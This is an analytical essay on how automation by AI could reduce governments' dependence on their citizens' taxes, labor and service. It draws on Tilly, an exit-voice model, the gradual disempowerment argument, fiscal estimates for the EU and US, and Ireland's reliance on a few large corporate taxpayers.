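# Measuring Citizens' Leverage over Governments in an Automating Economy

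## What governments have needed from their people

Citizens' leverage over a government is their ability to change what it does, either because it needs something from them or because they can remove it. Elections are the visible source of this leverage, but there is an older one. Governments have needed their people's money, work, military service and everyday obedience, which gives rulers a reason to keep them content. This dependence has drawn new attention since 2025 because AI may come to do much of what people now do, including as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments could then need their people less, even if elections and constitutions stay the same.

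Of these needs, money has been studied the longest. A government funded by taxes needs people to earn, spend and declare their income, and it collects more when they don't resist paying. Scholars call the resulting exchange tax bargaining. People accept taxes, and rulers concede services, rights or a say in government in return. How often this happens today is disputed. The usual contrast is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by rents from outside the domestic economy rather than by taxes on its people. A rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, such as an oil field, in excess of the cost of production.

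Work generates most of the income that governments tax. It also staffs the state, which cannot enforce laws without clerks, inspectors and judges. Soldiers and police have more leverage over a government than most employees because they can turn on it or stand aside while others do. Political scientists call it defection when soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out orders.

Governments have needed everyday compliance too, though it is harder to see. Most people file returns, answer censuses and obey court orders without anyone forcing them. People have also known things their rulers did not, such as how much a field yields. According to a Cato Institute review of political scientist David Stasavage's history of democracy, writing, geometry and accounting helped state bureaucracies and weakened this information advantage. Technology was therefore reducing people's leverage long before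 computers.

Votes differ from the other things governments have needed from their people because the constitution provides for them. They make a government accountable, meaning that its people can question and sanction it, whether or not it needs anything else from them. Much of the argument about AI is about whether votes alone can keep governments accountable.

### How need turned into rights

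The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, gave the best-known account of how rulers came to concede rights. He compared early European states to protection rackets. Rulers fought wars to hold off rivals, and took the men and money they needed from the populations they controlled. British taxes, for example, rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Where people resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Those concessions then limited what rulers could do in the next war. This process was unplanned, and Tilly contrasted it with the experience of states that emerged through decolonization and got their weapons and military expertise from foreign patrons. Their rulers had much less to bargain over at home, and their armies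 came to overshadow every other organization in the country.

France, which Tilly discusses in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), is the clearest case of voting rights expanding with military service. Until 1792 the revolutionary constitution reserved the vote for "active" citizens, roughly the adult men who were independent and paid substantial taxes. That autumn the revolutionaries dropped the distinction, largely because they held that men liable for military service should help elect the government for which they risked their lives. Many people still resisted conscription. When the Republic called for a great levy of troops in March 1793, an armed crowd in the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, shouted for the killing of the "patriots" who were exposing citizens to death. Between 1798 and 1805, almost every département south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon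 listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as missing.

Two of the general propositions Tilly drew from this history are useful for measurement because researchers can count most of the conditions they name. He argued that broad citizenship depends on extensive domestic taxation, broad class coalitions and the recruitment of large armies from the home population. He also argued that binding consultation, in which a government must consult its citizens about who governs and how, depends on representation in tax matters, civilian control of the military and domestic taxation rather than revenue that the state draws directly from exports.

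Tilly himself wrote that the 1985 essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and he did not think that states elsewhere had to follow the European path. A more recent comparison is consistent with his argument. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) coded 40 cases from 31 past polities and found that reliance on income from outside the general population (mines, trade routes, royal estates, slave labor, war booty) accounted for about half of the variation in its index of autocracy. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because autocrats seized sources of income such as mines.

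Similar needs also produced very different states, which is harder for Tilly to explain. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) compares Prussia with Switzerland. The two had close cultural roots and similar feudal institutions, and both faced external threats, yet Prussia became a militarized autocracy while the Swiss built a state from self-governing cantons upward. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the difference as a contest in which the state and society each invest in their own strength. If one side starts far ahead, the other gives up and the stronger side invests less too. If they start roughly level, each keeps investing to keep up with the other, and both grow strong. A military threat can therefore push a country toward shared power or toward despotism, depending on the initial balance between state and society. On this view, a ruler's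 need for soldiers gives people a chance to win concessions, but whether they succeed depends on how well they can organize.

### When need gives people a hold

A small game-theoretic model in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) makes precise the gap between a government's need for its citizens and their leverage over it. In the model, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example through a new tax. She can put up with the loss (loyalty), protest at a cost *c* (voice), or withdraw (exit). Exit includes emigrating, moving money abroad, working less or voting for the opposition. Exit is worth *E* to her, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. The government values her continued loyalty at *L*.

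Suppose she protests and the government ignores her. If *E* is zero or less, she has nowhere better to go and stays loyal. The government keeps both the tax and her loyalty, so it had no reason to give way. If *E* is above zero, she leaves. Ignoring her then leaves the government with the tax, worth 1, while giving way would have left it with her loyalty, worth *L*. It gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call such a government dependent on her, and a government with *L* of 1 or less autonomous. She needs both conditions, a dependent government and a credible exit. (She also has to find protest worth the trouble, which means that 1 − *c* must be at least as large as *E*.)

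East Germany shows what happens when one condition, the ability to leave, is missing. The regime relied on its citizens to keep the economy running, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving. For decades they stayed quiet, and most observers thought the government was fairly independent of them. Then in May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria. Once East Germans could get out again, they filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government gave way. It had depended on its citizens all along, but nobody could have inferred this from their earlier behavior.

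For the same reason, protest is not a simple measure of leverage. A government that depends on people with good exit options will avoid provoking them, so the most powerful citizens may never need to protest. A lack of protest can therefore mean either that citizens are powerful or that they are helpless. The model also assumes that people can already act together, which is often the hard part in practice.

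Technology has already reduced governments' need for soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and finds that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, while weapons that strike precisely from a distance made them less desirable in the late twentieth. (The study finds little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in the level of mobilization, so the French case above is better evidence about who gained the vote than about army size.) Hariri and Wingender argue in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023* that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so added to the pressure for political rights, and that tanks and aircraft later weakened that pressure. But no rich democracy took the vote away from its people when it gave up conscription. Perhaps rights, once won, outlast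 the need that produced them. Or perhaps governments' need for taxes and workers kept up the pressure, in which case losing that need too could put those rights at risk.

### The argument about AI and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take up that second possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their term for the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states through many small steps, without a takeover. They argue that states stay roughly in line with what people want partly through explicit control, such as voting, and partly because states rely on human participation. This reliance may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

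Governments have relied on their people for tax revenue, enforcement and law. If AI systems come to do much of the labor and innovation, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state will have less reason to invest in people's skills and productivity. Today a government cannot antagonize its police and army too much, or harm the population it recruits them from, because they may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken that constraint. People also use discretion when they write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems take over some of that work, there will be less room for human discretion, and the law may become too complex for the people who live under it to follow.

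All of this could happen without anyone wanting the outcome. Governments would automate because rival states do, because AI administrators may cost less than human ones, and because software does not take bribes or build a power base. For a while the results might look good, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but they would decide less as politicians increasingly turned to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

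Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income, would give the state leverage over its citizens. People would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not test them. The claim that most needs evidence is that governments become less responsive as they depend less on their people, where responsiveness means how far policy changes in the direction that people, or a group of them, want. Kulveit and colleagues support this claim mainly by comparison with rentier states, and political scientists still dispute whether oil revenue weakens democracy. An oil monarchy that never held competitive elections also differs from a democracy that has held them for a century. In Clark and colleagues' terms, a vote for the opposition is a form of exit,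 and it threatens an elected government however little tax the voter pays. The argument therefore also requires votes to lose their force, and this part has the least evidence.

Others have since repeated the argument but added little to that evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) bases its case for taxing AI use partly on the same comparison, and lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries, so poverty is a poor indicator of whether their governments ignore citizens.

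### From the argument to indicators

Kulveit and colleagues call for measurement but cover political metrics in a single sentence. They list the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security forces; and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. They give no formulas or data sources for these metrics and leave open where the critical thresholds lie.

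Each item is flawed as a measure. Statutes grew long and complicated well before AI, for reasons such as lobbying and old compromises. A count of AI systems in government would give the same weight to a ministry that uses one to edit letters and a ministry that lets one decide asylum claims. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them is an unsolved research question. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is what needs measuring, so listing it doesn't provide a way to do so. The political list also omits tax revenue, the first step in their argument about states. The closest item is labor's share of national income, which they put among the economic metrics.

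Work in 2026 has not filled the gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures disempowerment in individual people's use of chatbots and treats structural disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. For detection, it suggests only forecasting methods or long-running studies.

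Political science and public finance offer more usable data, although researchers collected most of it for other purposes. The indicators fall into three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | What it records | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | What the state needs from its people | Share of revenue from taxes on wages and payrolls; number of soldiers and police; willingness to pay tax | People may have no way to withhold what the state needs |
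| Formal institutions | What the rules allow | Suffrage, free elections, freedom of association, powers of parliament and courts | The rules can stay in place while they decide less |
| Responsiveness | What governments do when people want something | Match between opinion polls and later policy changes | Policy can match opinion by luck or goodwill, or because leaders shaped the opinion |

The best-known democracy scores belong mostly to the second kind, including the Electoral Democracy Index from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries on hundreds of political indicators. Tilly proposed rating states' democracy from 0 to 1 on how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far the government must consult citizens, and how well it protects them from arbitrary action. He put the average Western European state at about 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85. His ratings leave out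 taxes and conscription, which he treats as causes of democracy. These causes can weaken before democracy does, so the first kind needs separate treatment.

East Germany in early 1989 would have scored high on dependence and low on the other two kinds. The opposite can also happen. Suppose an invented country, Marland, draws 55 percent of its revenue from wages and payrolls and keeps 40,000 soldiers. Thirty years later the wage share is 15 percent, because taxes on a few AI companies bring in most of the money, and 5,000 soldiers supervise drones. Marland still holds elections every four years, counts the votes honestly and has a free press, so it scores 0.9 on an index of formal institutions in both years. Its dependence on its people has fallen by more than two thirds. Neither measure shows whether Marlanders have lost anything. To find out, they would have to look at how often the government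 acted when most people wanted a change, such as cheaper housing or a limit on the electricity that goes to data centers. If it used to act on six in ten such wishes and still does, votes have been enough to keep it responsive so far. If it now acts on three in ten, that fits the pattern Kulveit and colleagues describe, though a long debt crisis could also produce it.

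## Where government revenue comes from and how automation would change it

Marland's 55 percent is an example of labor-tied revenue, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages and payrolls. For a real country, this share is the sum of income tax on wages and the social contributions and payroll taxes that workers and employers pay, divided by total government revenue. The rest of the revenue includes taxes on consumption (such as value-added tax), company profits and other capital income, and property. It also includes non-tax revenue such as fees, foreign aid and dividends from state companies.

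Researchers identify rentier states by their resource share, the part of revenue that comes from oil, gas and minerals, whether the government collects it as a tax, a royalty or a dividend. The political economist Giacomo Luciani set the best-known threshold in the 1980s. His "allocation states" get more than 40 percent of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources, and their spending is a large share of the economy. Saudi Arabia, where oil brought in about 60 percent of revenue in 2024, is well above the threshold. The 40 percent figure is a convention, and a swing in the oil price can move a country across it within a year. For automation, the requirement that the revenue be foreign is more important, because a government that lived on taxes from AI companies selling to its own population would count as an ordinary tax state, even if it hardly needed to tax wages.

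The OECD's *Revenue Statistics* groups taxes by what governments tax. In the average member country in the early 2020s, personal income tax and social contributions each brought in about a quarter of tax revenue, taxes on goods and services a little under a third, and taxes on company profits about an eighth. The mix varies a lot between countries. Germany raises more than a third of its tax revenue through social contributions, while Denmark collects almost none and relies on income tax instead. Both governments still depend heavily on wages. The tables don't give a total for revenue tied to labor, because personal income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and pensions. The tables for member countries also leave out most non-tax revenue.

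The Government Revenue Dataset from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations University institute, is more useful for rentier states. It combines international and national sources for nearly 200 countries since 1980. It separates resource revenue from other revenue, though the data for many countries and years don't allow this. Some entries cover only the central government, and accounting practices differ. For example, Norway collects much of its oil money as a tax on company profits, while other producers take royalties or dividends.

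Estimates of the labor-tied share of revenue differ even for the United States. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, puts it at about two-thirds of federal revenue. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) puts it at about three-quarters of federal tax revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a longer RAND report, gives 84 percent for 2024, but it counts all individual income tax, including tax on investment income. The two lower figures are closer to the definition used here.

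Comparing countries is harder still. The Transformer newsletter's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* compares the 84 percent figure for the US federal government with 42 percent for Britain, the share of government tax revenue that came from income tax and national insurance in 2024/25. The British total includes value-added tax, but the US federal total leaves out the sales taxes Americans pay to states and localities, so the two figures don't show that the US government depends on its workers twice as much as the British government does.

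### Who bears a tax

The person or company legally required to pay a tax may not be the one who bears its cost. Employers pay part of most payroll taxes, but they tend to offset this with lower wages, so economists usually count the whole tax as a tax on labor. Shareholders, workers and customers each bear part of a tax on company profits, in proportions that economists dispute.

Consumption taxes also fall largely on wages, because most people spend what they earn. In the model in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), a constant consumption tax at rate $\tau_C$ has the same effect as a tax of $\tau_C/(1+\tau_C)$ on wages plus a one-time tax at that same reduced rate on the wealth people already own. A 25 percent sales tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. The two are equivalent because people can buy the same amount over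 their lives whether the government taxes their money when they receive it or when they spend it.

Labor-tied revenue therefore understates how much of a government's money starts out as wages. It may also overstate workers' leverage. In Clark and colleagues' model, a government's need gives people leverage only if they can withdraw what the government needs, and workers whose employers withhold the tax every month bear it but cannot easily stop paying it.

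### Running short of money and needing workers' money

Citizens' leverage depends on whether governments will still need taxes from workers. Most writing about AI and taxes is about whether governments will run short of money, which can have a different answer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to labor and 40 to capital. The government taxes labor income at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent.

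| Case | Total income | Labor's share of income | Revenue | Paid by labor | Labor's part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Labor's share falls | 100 | 50% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Labor's share falls, economy grows by a tenth | 110 | 50% | 33 | 22 | 67% |
| Labor's share falls, capital tax rises to 24 percent | 100 | 50% | 32 | 20 | 62.5% |

In the second row, revenue falls from 32 to 30 percent of income because income has moved from labor to capital, which the government taxes at half the rate. Growth of about 7 percent would offset the loss in absolute terms, and in the third row the government has more revenue than before. But growth leaves the share of revenue that comes from labor at 67 percent. Raising the tax on capital to make up the lost revenue, as in the last row, reduces labor's share further.

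A much larger fall in labor's share of income could leave workers' total earnings almost unchanged. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models an extreme case in which labor's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. GDP in that case is about a third higher than it would be without AI, so total labor income hardly changes (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The paper points this out, and Tabarrok (2026) stresses it in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*.

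At the invented tax rates, the government's revenue would rise from 32 to about 38 units. Workers would still pay about 24 units, but their share would fall from 75 to 62 percent. If they all stopped paying, the government would still collect more than 14 units, compared with 8 before. Fewer people would be earning, because nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in this scenario.

### An estimate for Europe

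Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, apply the same arithmetic to the 27 countries of the European Union and add the spending side. They start from an identity for the government's deficit before interest payments, $b$, as a share of value added (what the economy produces, less the inputs it uses up):

$$b = s_E - T_L - T_K - T_c - \tilde{\tau}$$

- $s_E$ is spending on public services such as health care and education, 18.3 percent of value added in 2023.
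- $T_L = \tau_L s_L$ is revenue from labor. The average tax rate on labor, $\tau_L$, was 37.0 percent and labor's share of value added, $s_L$, was 51.9 percent, which gives 19.2 percent of value added.
- $T_K = \tau_K(1-s_L)$ is revenue from capital, which receives the remaining 48.1 percent. The rate, $\tau_K$, was 19.6 percent, so this brings in 9.4 percent.
- $T_c = \tau_c(1-s_E)$ is revenue from consumption taxes. The rate, $\tau_c$, was also 19.6 percent, by coincidence. In the model, people privately consume everything that doesn't go into public services, and the tax brings in 16.0 percent.
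- $\tilde{\tau}$ is the rest of the budget, meaning other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added.

With tax rates unchanged, automation can then affect the deficit only through labor's share and the share of public services:

$$\Delta b = (1+\tau_c)\,\Delta s_E - (\tau_L-\tau_K)\,\Delta s_L$$

The gap between the two tax rates is 17.4 percentage points, so every point that labor's share loses adds 0.174 points to the deficit.

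Bastani and colleagues estimate the changes by modeling production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. A newly automated task costs 20 percent less at first. Wages rise because the savings attract investment and because they assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work. Higher wages make public services more expensive relative to other things, an effect called Baumol's cost disease, because teaching and nursing use a lot of labor.

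The effect on the deficit depends on how much the government expands services. If it expands them in line with demand, output rises by 12 percent and the deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added. Of that increase, 0.79 points come from the shift of income toward capital and 0.09 from the higher cost of services. If the government instead keeps the quantity of services fixed, output rises by 14 percent and the deficit falls by 1.54 points, because services take up a smaller share of a larger economy. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3 percent that people would want.

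Bastani and colleagues did not set out to measure dependence on workers, but their tax rates and results are enough to work it out.

| EU-27, percent of value added | 2023 | After automation, services follow demand | After automation, services fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 18.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Labor taxes | 19.2 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| Capital taxes | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Consumption taxes | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
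| Change in deficit, in points | | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Labor's part of the three taxes | 43% | 40% | 39% |

The deficit rises in one case and falls in the other, but the share of revenue that comes from labor falls by three or four points in both. A finance ministry that watched only the deficit would see an improvement in the last column, even though the state depends least on wages there. These modest changes come from a substantial shock. Labor's share of income falls by about five points, as much as it fell in the global corporate sector between 1975 and 2012.

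The finding that automation raises deficits is fairly robust when public services follow demand. It holds in every member state, even if public services automate as fast as the private sector. The deficit rises over three times as much in Slovakia or Greece as in Luxembourg or the Netherlands, mainly because some countries tax labor much more heavily than capital and others only a little more.

The result for fixed services depends on who owns the new machines. If foreigners own them, the deficit rises in that case too, because part of the income leaves the country before the government can tax it. But governments that raise cash benefits only in line with prices or wages would save enough to cover the increase in the deficit in every EU-wide scenario. The model leaves out unemployment, which would cut labor-tax revenue and raise spending on benefits. Bastani and colleagues present their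 scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Estimates for the United States

The US federal government also taxes labor more heavily than capital, though by how much depends on the comparison. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists top rates of 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Profits paid out to a top-rate shareholder are taxed twice, at about 40 percent in total, no lower than the top rate on wages. But investors can postpone the second tax by not selling their shares, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments often avoid it.

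Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be most affected, and their high pay makes them important taxpayers. RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or have to sell at cost.

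Price and Suresh examine both a complete replacement of human labor and a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce. They estimate that the budget shock from the transition would be equivalent to a recession, even if the displaced workers find similar pay elsewhere. If AI is sold at monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, and Congress would need to roughly double corporate tax rates to collect as much from those profits as it did from the wages. If AI is sold at cost, competition pushes prices down and may leave little profit to tax.

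How AI is priced also affects citizens' leverage. Under monopoly, a government could cover its shortfall by taxing AI profits, but it would then depend on a few companies instead of millions of workers. If AI sells at cost, the government has less revenue but also fewer alternatives to taxing what people still earn and spend. Selling AI at cost could therefore give citizens more leverage even though it looks worse for the budget, at least while most people still have wages.

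Other forecasts are less pessimistic about revenue. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), which summarizes work by Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, puts the gain in federal revenue at up to $216 billion by 2030, or 3.3 percent above the official baseline, if AI greatly speeds up growth. The gain would be larger if less of the new income went to capital. RAND starts from lost jobs and Yale from faster growth, which probably explains much of the difference in outlook.

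The think tank ITIF (2026) goes further and argues that labor's share would have to fall sharply before revenue fell at all. It expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, and notes that labor's share in the United States mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a sudden fiscal crisis, but it is a weaker guide to how much the state will need workers if AI can also do the new jobs. Revenue can also hold up well while the part that comes from labor declines, as it did in the invented economy.

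### Moving taxes off labor

If labor's share did collapse, higher tax rates on wages couldn't save the system. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a labor tax can raise as a share of output:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, so $1-\alpha$ is labor's, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut back on work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and labor's share is 60 percent, the ceiling is 46 percent of output, far above the roughly 25 percent of GDP that American governments collect in all taxes. At a labor share of 30 percent, the ceiling is 26 percent of output, about enough to fund the present state, but reaching it would take an 87 percent tax on wages. At a labor share of 10 percent, the ceiling is below 10 percent of output.

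Korinek and Lockwood's alternative has two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. Replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood generally prefer consumption taxes to taxes on the normal return on capital (the minimum return an investor needs to go ahead), which discourage saving and investment. Taxes on rents don't have that drawback, and would become more valuable as capital's share of income grew.

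In the second, more speculative stage, AI systems would use a growing share of resources for things no human consumes, such as building more AI. A consumption tax would not cover this use, so governments would have to tax AI capital itself. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent a year.

This is a plan for raising revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood don't examine how it would affect citizens' leverage. Their equivalence gives a partial answer. A consumption tax falls on wages and existing wealth, so as wages shrink, more of the revenue comes from people who own things. In the limiting case with no labor, they show that raising the consumption tax ever higher and paying the revenue back equally to everyone would make people's consumption nearly equal. Almost all spending power would then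 come from state payments. The accounts would still show millions of consumers paying tax, but most would be returning money the government had given them.

They also suggest preparing now, for instance through sovereign wealth funds that buy shares in AI companies. Income from such funds would count as non-tax revenue, like the returns on an oil fund.

The most discussed tax on AI itself is a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage tax to that bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report it to the government. If outside tests could not verify the count, the government would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, carry out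 an audit with access to the model's internals. Because the tax applies where people use AI, countries without AI companies could collect it too.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, because taxing what companies buy to produce other things makes production less efficient. This exemption could leave a narrow tax base if businesses buy most of the tokens. People who run models on their own hardware would also be hard to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as a problem for further research.

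American politicians have suggested broader taxes. According to the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes taxes aimed at AI, Senator Kelly has suggested taxing the AI industry's profits or revenues, and Senator Sanders wants excise taxes on automation technology.

Irwin and colleagues also present token taxes as a defense against gradual disempowerment. But if their comparison with rentier states holds, a token tax that raised a lot of money would add to the danger, unless AI companies passed the tax on to customers who paid it out of their wages. Irwin and colleagues leave open how much of the tax the companies would pass on.

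## Tax revenue that depends on a few large companies

If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, a government would have far fewer taxpayers and depend more on each one. The methods economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market can also be used to measure how far tax revenue depends on a few taxpayers.

The simplest is the share of a tax that comes from the top three or top ten payers. It ignores how unevenly those payers split the bill, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares:

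$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share that company $i$ pays, as a fraction. Squaring gives large payers much more weight than small ones. If $n$ companies pay equal amounts, the index is $1/n$. The inverse of the index, $1/H$, is therefore the number of equal payers that would produce the same index, and is called the effective number of payers.

Take two invented countries. In Evenland, ten companies each pay 5 percent of the corporate tax. In Topland, three companies pay 20, 15 and 10 percent. In both, thousands of small companies pay the rest and add almost nothing to the index. (If 5,000 equal companies paid Evenland's other half, they would add 0.00005.)

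| | Evenland | Topland |
|---|---|---|
| Top three payers' share | 15% | 45% |
| Top ten payers' share | 50% | just over 45% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.025 | 0.0725 |
| Effective number of payers | 40 | about 14 |
| Leading companies' share of all government revenue, if corporate tax is a fifth of it | 10% | 9% |

Evenland's top-ten share is slightly higher, but Topland's index is almost three times as high. Topland would lose a fifth of its corporate tax if it lost its largest payer, while Evenland would lose a twentieth. Corporate tax's share of total revenue, shown in the last row, matters as much as the index. If that share were only 2 percent in Topland, losing all three companies would reduce the government's revenue by at most 2 percent.

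### Ireland's three largest taxpayers

Ireland looks a lot like Topland. In 2025, 84,591 companies paid Irish corporation tax, according to *Corporation Tax*, an annual report from Revenue, the country's tax authority. The ten largest corporate groups paid 59 percent of the €32.9 billion total, and foreign multinationals of all sizes paid 87 percent. In 2008, the top ten groups paid about a third, according to *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin 2026).

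The *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, Ireland's official budget watchdog, names the three biggest payers as Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple. Eli Lilly, a drug company, paid 18 percent of the total in 2025, and Microsoft paid about 17 percent over the two years to June 2026. The Council's December 2026 report puts the top three's share at about 43 percent for 2025, according to *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). If these are the same three companies, Apple paid about 8 percent. Splitting the other 16 points equally among the remaining seven groups in the top ten gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.07, or 14 effective payers. This is a rough estimate, partly because Microsoft's share covers a different period.

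Together the three paid about €14 billion, just under a tenth of all Irish government revenue. Income tax and social insurance brought in about €56 billion, based on the totals in Revenue's *Headline Results 2025*, so Ireland still depends much more on people's earnings than on three companies. But the two sources overlap, because the top ten groups also provide about 43,000 jobs at an average of nearly €119,000 a year. If one of them left, the state might also lose much of the tax on its employees' wages. Multinationals in just three sectors account for almost 30% of the tax and social insurance the state collects, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's reliance on multinationals extends 'far beyond' corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026).

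Ireland can show what happens when a few companies become very important to tax revenue, but not what happens when automation means a state no longer needs its workers, because the companies' taxes have added to taxes on labor rather than replaced them. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026) projects that income tax and corporation tax will both make up a larger share of tax revenue by 2030, while the share from value-added tax and excise falls.

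### What tax secrecy hides

Revenue keeps each company's tax payments confidential and even withholds some counts of fewer than ten companies, so outsiders have had to guess what each company pays. Cronin estimated that three groups paid 46 percent of corporation tax in 2024, but he had no public accounts for their Irish subsidiaries and called the estimates cruder than he would like. The official top-ten share is compatible with very different levels of concentration. If the ten groups paid equal parts of their 59 percent, there would be about 29 effective payers, but if one of them paid nearly all of it, there would be three.

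Two new rules have lifted some of this secrecy. US accounting standards now require public companies to report the tax on profits they pay in any country that receives at least 5 percent of their worldwide total. EU rules require large multinationals to publish their revenue, profit and tax for each member state. Under the US rule, a company that pays $20 billion worldwide could still pay Ireland $900 million without having to report it. Companies also use different financial years, and one-off payments can distort the figures. Apple reported $17.1 billion of Irish tax for the year to September 2025, but most of that was back tax from a court case.

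Confidentiality also makes it hard to see when companies leave. Finance Dublin, a trade publication, notes that nobody outside the tax authority can know exactly which groups have left Ireland or cut back their operations there. The authority could help by publishing the Herfindahl index, which doesn't name any company. But there are so few large payers that each might be able to use the index to estimate what the others pay.

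### Spending the windfall

Ireland's Department of Finance estimates that €18.4 billion of corporation tax in 2025, more than half the total, was a windfall, meaning that activity in the domestic economy can't explain it. The department estimates a windfall of €18.8 billion for 2026. Without that money, the Council says, the government would have a deficit of almost €11 billion this year instead of a surplus.

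In 2024 the government set up two funds to save some of the windfall, one for the costs of an aging population and one for infrastructure, climate and nature. But according to Turner, the Council calculates that the government will spend about 90 percent of the corporation tax expected in 2028–2030. Planned transfers to the funds total €71 billion over 2026–2030, but surpluses total just under €28 billion, so the government will have to borrow some of what it saves. Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025) describes a letter in which the finance minister, Simon Harris, defended the large 2026 budget as necessary to move away from temporary measures and said it would help pay for infrastructure.

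The Council is mainly worried that the receipts could fall as fast as they rose. Saving them would also weaken large taxpayers' leverage over the government, because the state could lose one of them without cutting services. A company's threat to leave is much more serious once its taxes pay for nurses and pensions. The share of the windfall that a government spends is therefore worth tracking, along with the share of its revenue that comes from a few companies.

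Even the timing of companies' tax payments can disrupt the budget. In September 2026, multinationals paid some of their corporation tax early, and the month's receipts rose to €4.9 billion, from €1.8 billion a year before. The Department of Finance then had to lower its near-term forecast (McNally, 2026, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*).

### When a large taxpayer wants something

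In Clark and colleagues' model, a government gives way to those it depends on if they have a credible exit option. A large multinational often meets both conditions. It can move taxable profits to another country by transferring patents between subsidiaries, even if its factories and staff stay where they are. Some people therefore worry that a government funded by a few such companies will answer to them before it answers to voters.

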